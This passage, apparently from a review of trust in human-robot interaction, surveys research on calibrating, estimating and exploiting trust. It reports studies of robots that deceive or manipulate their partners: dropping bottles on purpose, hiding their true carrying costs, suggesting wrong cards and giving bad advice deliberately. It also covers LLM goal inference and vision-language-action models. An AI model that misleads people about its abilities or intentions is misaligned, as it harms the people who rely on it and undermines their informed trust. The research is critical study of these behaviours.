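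Failing deliberately can increase the robot's expected reward because dropping all three bottles loses at most 0.9 points, while letting the robot take the glass loses 7.8 points on average. The failures are worthwhile if they make the person at least about 12 percentage points less likely to let the robot take the glass. With the original reward of one point per bottle, the reduction would have to be about 38 percentage points.

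Another planner, which maximised trust instead of the score, had an average score of −1.65 over 10,000 simulated runs, compared with −1.36 for the planner that maximised the score. The difference is statistically significant, but both figures come from the same fitted model of human trust. No participant worked with a robot that failed on purpose, although the paper's abstract mentions this behaviour right after describing the human experiments.

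Deliberate failure is also a crude way to calibrate trust. The robot handles bottles perfectly, so dropping them on purpose misleads people about its skill with bottles so that they will be careful with the glass. In Lee and See's terms, it improves trust in one function by damaging trust in another. A robot with a voice or a warning light could instead warn people that it often drops glasses.

The simulation also treats a drop the same way whatever the robot does afterwards. But people in the experiment by Tabatabaei and colleagues trusted a robot more after a failed grasp if it showed that it was aware of the failure, so a planner might misjudge how much a deliberate drop would lower trust.

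### Capability and intention

A person who realised that the robot had dropped the bottles on purpose would probably question its intentions as well as its ability to grip. The planner has no variable for doubts about intentions. Chen and colleagues assume that people "will not expect the robot to deceive them on purpose", and that trust therefore depends mainly on the robot's apparent ability.

*Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, by Xie, Bodala and colleagues, suggests that a single trust score leaves out too much. In the experiment, 200 participants worked with a simulated robot drone, and another 200 believed a human player was controlling it. The drone was either capable or not, and either took risks or avoided them. Participants watched its results in five search scenarios, then decided whether to let it map terrain and fight fires, without seeing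 how it did on those tasks. They lost points if they took control.

The drone's apparent willingness to take risks had opposite effects on different people. In Xie and colleagues' statistical model, moving a person's rating of that willingness from the bottom of the scale to the top multiplied the odds of handing over control by about nine for people who preferred the riskier option themselves, and divided those odds by about six for people who did not. (In the mapping task, the choice was between accuracy and coverage instead of risk.) A robot that tracked only overall trust would miss this difference. A model that used only stated trust fit the data worse than the full model did, by about as much as a model that left out intention.

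People also carried the two judgements over to new tasks separately. Their ratings of the drone's capability changed less when it moved on to mapping, which again involved taking photographs in bad weather, than when it moved on to fire-fighting. Their ratings of its attitude to risk changed less when it moved on to fire-fighting, which again required choosing between safer and riskier places. If Ana judged the robot the same way, seeing it clear bottles might convince her that it could grip a glass, but not that it would handle her best glass as carefully as she wanted.

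Participants who believed that a person was flying the drone reported more trust but did not hand over control significantly more often. A planner that estimated trust from questionnaires alone could therefore overestimate how much people would rely on the robot.

### Robots that gain from a false impression

Chen and colleagues' robot has the same reward as its human partner. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, Losey and Sadigh (2019) examine what a robot might do if its interests differ from its partner's.

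In the main example, a robot and a person set a table over two turns. Each can bring up to two plates per turn, but they cannot carry plates at the same time. Both score a point for every plate on the table, no matter who brought it. Carrying *u* plates in one turn costs the robot 0.2*u*² points and the person 0.25*u*². If the person knows the robot's costs, the robot brings two plates on each turn and scores 2.4, while the person carries none and scores 4.

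Now suppose the person does not know these costs. For a robot with carrying cost θ*u*², a second plate adds 3θ to the cost and one point to the score, so a straightforward robot would bring a single plate only if θ were more than about a third. When this robot brings one plate, a trusting person concludes that carrying is hard for it and brings two plates on the next turn. The robot now scores 2.8 and the person 2. The robot has gained 0.4 points by making the person lose 2, and the table has three plates instead of four.

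Suspicion helps only if the person has some other information. In the example, a suspicious person who was already fairly sure that the robot found carrying easy could not be misled, and the robot brought all four plates. A suspicious person who knew almost nothing about how hard the robot found carrying still carried two.

Losey and Sadigh also tested whether people would misread a robot's goal. Ten volunteers used a keyboard to balance a simulated pendulum while a virtual robot pushed it too. In one version the robot always helped, and in the other it unbalanced the pendulum at the start to make people take over. People did control the pendulum for more of the time in the second version, but it stayed upright for less.

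On a seven-point scale, agreement that the robot wanted to keep the pendulum upright fell from 5.60 to 3.45, even though this was still one of its goals. People rated their understanding of its goal almost as highly as before (5.05, down from 5.45), although that understanding had become less accurate. The experiment shows that people can misread such behaviour, but not that a planner would discover the trick by itself, because the robot followed a simple rule written by the researchers.

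Losey and Sadigh argue that such methods can help people who would otherwise let a robot do too much, such as patients who need to exercise an arm after a stroke. In another simulation, a robot helping to push a table first pulled it away from the goal, which persuaded its partner to push harder and improved the outcome for both. But when the simulated partner did not learn from the robot's actions, the pulling could waste effort. A patient could also agree in advance to let a robot sometimes withhold help, which would allow the exercise without misleading the patient about the robot's goal.

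### A deceptive robot in a memory game

While the pendulum robot misled people through its movements, Rossi, Esposito and colleagues (2023), in *ERROR*, tested a robot that lied in words. It helped 37 people play a game of matching pairs of cards, using their earlier moves to estimate what they believed and were trying to do. For 20 participants it always tried to help, while for the other 17 it suggested a wrong card 20% of the time.

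Participants rated the deceptive robot as less reliable (p = 0.011) and had less faith that it would perform well in untried situations (p = 0.046). They accepted its advice less often the more wrong suggestions it made. Some did not realise that it was deceiving them on purpose.

The experiment cannot separate the effect of deception from that of error. A robot that made the same number of honest mistakes might have lost just as much trust, especially among people who did not notice that the robot intended to deceive them. Rossi and colleagues also did not include a robot without theory of mind, so the results do not show whether estimating beliefs made the lies more effective. Players could discover a wrong suggestion as soon as they turned over the card, whereas a person who carries two extra plates may never find out that the robot could have carried them.

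*RoboLeaks*, by Esposito, Rossi and colleagues, distinguishes deception that benefits the deceiver from deception that benefits someone else. The robot that brings one plate belongs to the first group, and the one that drops bottles to protect the glass arguably to the second. The researchers propose that when a robot deceives someone for that person's benefit, it should also give itself away with apparently involuntary signs, like those of a nervous person. They have not tested this, and note that most human signs of lying are unreliable. A plain statement of what the robot can do would be easier to interpret.

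### Can a reward for trust prevent manipulation?

A robot may manipulate people even when it shares their goal. In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Shi and Yang (2021) simulated a robot that advised a person on whether to wear protective gear at 15 possibly dangerous sites. The team lost points for injuries and wasted time. Some simulated people used their own judgement when they distrusted the advice, while others did the opposite of what the robot recommended.

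If the robot assumed that a distrustful person would do the opposite of what it advised, it sometimes gave bad advice on purpose, which lowered trust further and made the person easier to steer. It had no reason to do this if it assumed that the person would ignore its advice. The table shows average results for a robot with accurate sensors, when trust started at 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Robot's assumption about distrustful people | What they actually did | Points lost | Final trust |
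|---|---|---|---|
| They ignore advice | Ignored it | 711 | 0.48 |
| They do the opposite | Did the opposite | 768 | 0.22 |
| They do the opposite | Ignored it | 809 | 0.22 |
| They do the opposite, plus a reward for gaining trust | Did the opposite | 833 | 0.35 |
| They do the opposite, plus a reward for gaining trust | Ignored it | 763 | 0.35 |

In the third row, the robot gave bad advice because it wrongly assumed that people would do the opposite of what it said, and it lost both trust and points. Guo and colleagues therefore added a reward for gaining trust, which was largest at the start of the mission and then shrank. This removed most of the manipulation, but not when only one interaction remained. It also lowered the score when people really did do the opposite, because the bad advice had been effective with them.

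In a later paper, Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, found a way to limit that cost. At each step, the robot receives a bonus of

γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Φ is a score for the person's level of trust, *s* and *s*′ are the situations before and after the step, and γ is the discount on later rewards. Over *N* steps, the bonuses add up to γᴺΦ(end) − Φ(start), because all the scores in between cancel. The task reward that the robot gives up is therefore at most γᴺ times the increase in the expected final score. If Φ ranges from 0 to 2, the robot will give up at most two points of task reward for trust.

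This proof covers the team's performance but not the robot's honesty. In the simulation, trust depended only on how well the robot performed, so good performance was the only way to earn the bonus. A real robot might also earn it with a friendly voice. The bonus would also be counterproductive when people already trust a robot too much, as with the robot that usually drops the glass.

### Enough trust for the task

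Some researchers now propose aiming for sufficient trust rather than maximum trust. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) illustrates why. Of the scenarios it compared, trust was highest (73.2) with an unreliable robot that helped complete only 33.4% of tasks, while productivity was highest in a scenario where trust was lowest (38.2). Higher trust can therefore accompany lower performance under the simulation's rules, but the results don't show how often this happens in real teams. The simulation reproduced the published strength of only four of eight influences on trust.

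In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) propose "trust satisficing", in which a team seeks enough trust for its current task. A robot can try to build or repair trust when people trust it too little, and warn them about its limits when they trust it too much. The team can also reduce the trust it needs by giving people more control. For example, Ana could take the glass herself and leave the bottles to the clumsy robot. This would prevent the expensive mistake without the robot failing on purpose, and her trust in its grip on bottles could stay high.

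In Webb and Hunt's framework, each robot would keep one model of how much others trust it and another of how much it trusts them, because the evidence for each is different. For example, if a teammate monitors the robot more closely, that suggests the teammate trusts it less, while a teammate who breaks safety rules gives the robot a reason to trust them less. Webb and Hunt also want people to keep responsibility for moral decisions, such as whether a search robot should stop to help a civilian, even if they trust the robot a lot.

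This kind of planning requires the robot to estimate trust during a task, when questionnaires would get in the way. Webb and Hunt describe an experiment with 22 participants in which changes in trust correlated with how closely people's movements matched those of the robot they used most. *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026) used body language to predict which robot movements people would prefer based on trust, so that a robot could adjust its speed and distance without asking. Such signals are ambiguous, since a person may move away from a robot because they distrust it or because they need something across the room. A robot that wrongly inferred distrust might try to repair trust unnecessarily.

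## Robots that use language models to infer hidden goals

The table-clearing robot could estimate trust because its designers had fitted formulas for how people with each level of trust behave. Most tasks have no such formulas. A robot can instead use a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, to predict what a person with a particular goal would do. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) built a robot arm that works this way and tested it with five people.

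### A building game with two private pictures

The task comes from the board game La Boca. A person and the robot work from opposite sides of a space four cells wide, deep and high, and take turns placing or removing nine coloured pieces. Each has a picture of how the finished structure should look from their own side, and neither can see the other's picture. They can talk to each other. They succeed if they use every piece and the structure matches both pictures.

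The robot considers four pictures that the person might have. The researchers gave participants three of these and included the fourth as a decoy. Each picture starts with a probability of 25%, and the robot updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule, as the food-truck model did. To do this, it must estimate how likely someone with each picture would be to act and speak as the person just did. Mangalindan and colleagues use a language model for this estimate, which lists moves that someone with a particular picture might plausibly make, then scores how well they match the person's actual moves. Noisily rational choice could also supply the estimate, but the robot would have to solve a separate planning problem for every picture.

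This shortcut may make the robot overconfident. Each comparison covers all the person's moves so far. If the software multiplies the score into its previous estimate, as the researchers' equation implies, it counts the early moves again at every update. Suppose the four pictures start out equally likely, the first move is twice as likely under the true picture as under each of the others, and the second move fits all four equally well. The true picture should then have a probability of 40%, but counting the first move twice gives 57%. The researchers plan to work on better-calibrated estimates of uncertainty.

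The robot chooses its own move by giving the language model these probabilities, its own picture, the current structure and a record of the game. The model picks an intermediate aim and then a particular piece and position. An ordinary program checks that the piece is available, fits in the space, overlaps nothing and has support underneath. If the move breaks a rule, the program reports which one and the model revises the move. The checks don't prevent moves that are possible but unhelpful.

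Conversation affects both the robot's estimate and its plan. If the person suggests a move, the software converts the words into a piece and a position, and the robot can accept, change or reject the suggestion. It can also ask what the person meant.

The table-clearing robot calculated the value of each action directly from its estimate of trust. The building robot passes its estimate to a language model, whose output may depend on it too much or not at all. Testing the robot without the estimate is the only way to find out whether the estimate helps.

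### The pilot with five people

Five graduate students each worked with three versions of the robot, in random order. The first was the full system. The second had the same planning, conversation and checking software but did not estimate the person's picture. The third used a policy from reinforcement learning, in which two programs had practised the game together. Participants scored an average of 68.6 out of 100 on a trust questionnaire before they started.

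| | Full system | No estimate of the person's goal | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who finished | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Average number of steps | 5.2 | 6.4 | 10.2 |
| Average trust afterwards | 84.9 | 81.1 | 57.1 |

Four participants stopped playing with the reinforcement-learning robot after 8 to 14 steps because its behaviour frustrated them, so its average of 10.2 steps comes mostly from unfinished games.

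The full system updated its estimate only every second step, or about twice per game. The average probability it gave to the true picture started at 25% and rose with each update. But a typical game was nearly over by the second update, so the robot had little time to use what it had learned.

Estimating the person's goal raised average trust by only 3.8 points, compared with a 24-point gap between the simpler language-model robot and the reinforcement-learning one. Even this gain is uncertain, because with five participants a standard two-sided rank test cannot produce a p-value below 0.06, even if all five trust the full system more. The simpler version could also hold a conversation, so participants may have been able to tell it what they needed.

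The low trust in the reinforcement-learning robot seems justified, although its policy was not bad at the game. In simulation, two reinforcement-learning policies finished all ten games in an average of five steps. When one of them played with a language-model planner, the pair finished none. The policy had probably learned behavior that worked only with its training partner. Two language-model planners finished six games out of ten, whereas people working with a language-model robot always finished, so the people may have done much of the coordinating.

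How a robot talks can have a larger effect on trust. In *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, Heron and Lau (2026) had 29 people solve a mystery with a small robot that ran without a hidden operator. One version offered encouragement and responded to signs of frustration, while the other mostly answered questions. The main analysis excluded five sessions where speech recognition failed badly. In it, average trust was 77 for the responsive version and 59 for the other, on an adapted form of the questionnaire from the building game. Accuracy on the task was similar (66% and 60%).

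The responsive robot also gave helpful guidance in more of its turns (84% versus 68%), so people's trust in it may have been partly justified. When Heron and Lau included all 29 sessions, their estimate of the effect on this measure fell from about 13 points to seven, and the range of plausible values included zero.

### How well language models track what people know

Early tests suggested that a language model was a poor substitute for a person. *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) tested GPT-4 on written descriptions of 20 situations in which a person watched a robot. In one, the robot picked up a block and stepped left, and GPT-4 had to say whether the observer could tell where it was going. GPT-4 answered about as well as people did. But when the researchers added a sentence saying that the observer could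 not see the robot, which made "can't say" the right answer, GPT-4 gave that answer in only one of the 20 cases.

Verma and colleagues also showed 20 people a blurred video of a real robot, and 75% correctly chose "can't say". This human comparison covered only one of the 20 situations. In another test, GPT-4 changed its answers when asked repeatedly, but the results Verma and colleagues highlight came from the most random setting, where some inconsistency is expected.

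Those results describe a model from 2023. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested newer models that reason step by step before answering. They wrote new variations of false-belief stories so that the models could not have memorised the answers. In one, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, labels it "Nike shoes" himself and later reads the label. On five of the seven variations, Claude scored 100% with its reasoning on and 70% with it off, while GPT-5 scored 85%.

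Every model scored zero on the other two variations, except GPT-5, which scored half on one of them. In the variation that every model failed, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is out. The models answered that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues argue that the right answer is obvious only to someone who pictures the scene, presumably because Adu would immediately see the flower on the suitcase.

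This weakness matters for robots because what people know depends largely on what they can see. But a robot has cameras, so it doesn't have to rely on a language model to work out the layout of a room. It could calculate a person's line of sight, as Leonardo did, and give the model the result.

Better scores on such tests may also make little difference to users. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested, in conversations, methods that had improved two older language models' scores on theory-of-mind stories. The methods did not significantly improve results in maths, coding or editing. They did improve GPT-4o's scores for emotional support, but when 100 people compared responses from different versions of the models, the gains were often too small to notice. The study used chatbots rather than robots, but its results resemble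 the small difference in trust in the building game.

### When a false belief calls for help

The building robot always has a next move, but a household robot also has to decide whether to act. *MindHelper*, whose robot waited until David could not find his apple, tests this decision in simulated homes.

The challenge builds on *MindPower* (2025), in which a model watched a complete video and then wrote down what the person believed, what was true and what the robot should do. The instructions also required the model to state that the robot's desire was to help, a statement that users might mistake for evidence of goodwill.

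In *MindHelper*, events continue while the robot decides, and its actions change what happens next. The researchers' own system, MindClaw, keeps a table of where each object is and where each person thinks it is. After each observation, a component called the Trigger chooses whether to update the table, reason about the person's beliefs, plan an action or do nothing. The Trigger follows rules that another model extracted from earlier successes and failures, and uses a language model when no rule clearly applies.

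The comparison systems were general models that can interpret images or video. They received the same live observations and decided directly whether to act. The table shows MindClaw and three of the nine comparison systems.

| System | Stepped in at the right time when needed | Stayed silent when not needed | Average of the two | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindClaw | 35.7% | 99.9% | 67.8% | 14.4% |
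| GPT-5.4 | 10.6% | 99.5% | 55.1% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 12.1% | 94.3% | 53.2% | 0% |
| OneThinker | 0% | 100% | 50.0% | 0% |

OneThinker never did anything but still averaged 50%, so the average score makes the weaker systems look better than they were. The completion rates also show that good timing is not enough, since MindClaw often stepped in at the right moment but failed to help.

Removing the table of beliefs reduced MindClaw's completion rate to zero. Without the table, the Trigger failed to start an action in 76% of the cases that needed one. Removing the rules reduced the completion rate to 3.1%, mainly because the system often failed to record what people believed. These results are stronger evidence for explicitly tracking beliefs than those from the building game, though they come entirely from simulation.

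*MindHelper*'s results indicate how far people should trust MindClaw, although the paper did not measure trust. Suppose Ana needs help in 20% of situations. If the robot steps in, the chance that she needs help rises to about 99%. If it stays silent, the chance falls only to 14%, counting badly timed attempts as silence. Ana should therefore take its interventions seriously, but not assume from its silence that she doesn't need help. She should also check whether its proposed help would work.

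### An arm that shows which goal it has inferred

A robot can make its mistakes easier to correct by showing people what it has inferred. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, tested this with an arm that shares control with its user. The arm infers which object the person wants from camera images and joystick movements, using a vision system instead of a language model. It then combines the person's command *u*ₕ with its own command *u*ᵣ:

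*u* = (1 − α)*u*ₕ + α*u*ᵣ

The weight α increases with the arm's confidence. Suppose Ana pushes the joystick fully right towards a cup, but the arm infers that she wants a bottle on the left. If α is 0.6, the combined command is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2, so the arm drifts slowly left. Without feedback, Ana has to guess whether the arm has inferred the wrong goal or is slow to respond.

Twenty-five people used six versions of the arm to put groceries on shelves and sort recycling. One version had no automatic help, and another helped without showing what it had inferred. The other four gave different kinds of feedback:

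- a box on a screen around the object that the arm considered most likely
- boxes around all the possible objects, with a confidence score for each
- a spoken message whenever the most likely object changed
- spoken confidence scores for every object above 40%

The robot speaks its confidence scores aloud, but not when it is most uncertain. If three objects are equally likely, each has a confidence of about 33%, so the robot says nothing.

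All four kinds of feedback significantly increased the share of time the arm had inferred the right goal and reduced how often its inference changed. The software was the same with and without feedback, so the improvement came from people giving clearer commands once they could see or hear the arm's interpretation. The scouts had similarly learned more from commanders who saw reasons for the proposed routes.

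Feedback affected trust less consistently. In the recycling task, the single box significantly raised average trust, from 4.56 to 5.52 on a seven-point scale. No other kind of feedback raised trust significantly in either task. But the single box raised trust almost as much in the shelving task, from 4.40 to 5.28, so the experiment gives little evidence that the box's effect depended on the task.

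Preferences differed more clearly. For shelving, 52% of participants preferred the screen with all the confidence scores and 24% preferred the single box. For the more cluttered recycling task, 16% preferred the scores and 48% preferred the single box. One participant said they had not looked at the numbers while sorting. Participants also reported trusting the robot more with visual feedback than with spoken feedback.

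Some of this extra trust was probably deserved, since the arm inferred people's goals more accurately when it gave feedback. Belsare and colleagues could test this further by checking whether people corrected the arm when it had the wrong goal and left it alone when it had the right one. Their measure of corrections counted every change in the inferred goal, so it did not separate useful changes from harmful ones.

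### Vision-language-action models

Many current robots use a different approach, in which one large neural network turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Engineers call these networks vision-language-action models. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) defines such a model as a policy

*a*ₜ ~ π(· | *v*ₜ, *l*)

where *v*ₜ is what the cameras show, *l* is the instruction, and *a*ₜ is the robot's next action. The software divides the images and the instruction into small pieces, converts each piece into a list of numbers, and feeds them all into the network. Training usually makes the demonstrated actions more likely in the situations where people took them, so it is essentially behavioural cloning with an instruction added.

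These systems differ from older cloning systems mainly in scale and prior knowledge. *ActionCodec2* (2026) cites a model called Xiaomi-Robotics-1 that learned from more than 100,000 hours of real robot movements. Many start from a network that already connects images with language, and then need relatively few examples of a new task. According to DoNews' *NEO‑VLA推出原生视觉‑语言‑动作机器人策略* (2026), a model called NEO-VLA learned each of three real tasks from 50 demonstrations. When its developers trained it only on robot data, it lost much of its ability to understand language and succeeded in 10.7% of simulated tasks in varied scenes. Adding general image and language data raised its success rate to 69.4%.

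The instruction tells the robot what to do, so the robot doesn't have to infer a hidden goal. The robot may not even use the instruction. *LangForce* (2026) describes a model that succeeded in 47.8% of simulated tasks when trained with instructions and 44.6% when trained without them. The training and test scenes were so similar that the images alone usually revealed the task. If every training recording of a dirty mug showed someone washing it, a robot might wash Ana's mug even when she asked the robot to move it.

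The basic design also has no variable for what a person believes. If the input contains only the current images and an instruction such as "help Ana make coffee", it can be identical whether or not Ana knows that someone has swapped the sugar and salt. The network then cannot distinguish the two cases, however many demonstrations it has learned from. A network that also receives earlier images could learn to use Ana's absence during the swap. Any representation of her belief would be implicit, and researchers would have to test for it.

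Some newer models add an explicit intermediate step. *GazeVLA* (2026) first predicts an intention and then the movements to carry it out, which helps transfer skills from people to robots with different bodies. This intention guides the model's own next actions and is not an estimate of what someone else wants. Gao and colleagues note that a policy can also act without a separate planner or a model that predicts what will happen next.

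*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a model that writes out short steps before it moves. When sorting clothes, it might write that it will move the gripper closer to them. Writing these steps improved its progress on long tasks, and its developers argue that people can trust the robot more because they can read what it plans to do. They present this benefit as qualitative rather than measured. Google DeepMind has since released newer versions, including Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026. Le Fil Robotique's *Gemini Robotics 2.5 de Google atteint 96 % lors d'un essai* (2026) reports that this version had a 96% success rate in a factory trial.

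Such steps can be a poor guide, as when the system described earlier wrote intentions but mostly made no detectable motion. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* reviewed eight studies, including the scout game and the tidying robot, and found that none had checked whether the information given to people reflected the robot's internal reasoning. If a model writes a step before it moves, researchers could test the link directly by changing "left" to "right" in that step and seeing which way the arm goes.
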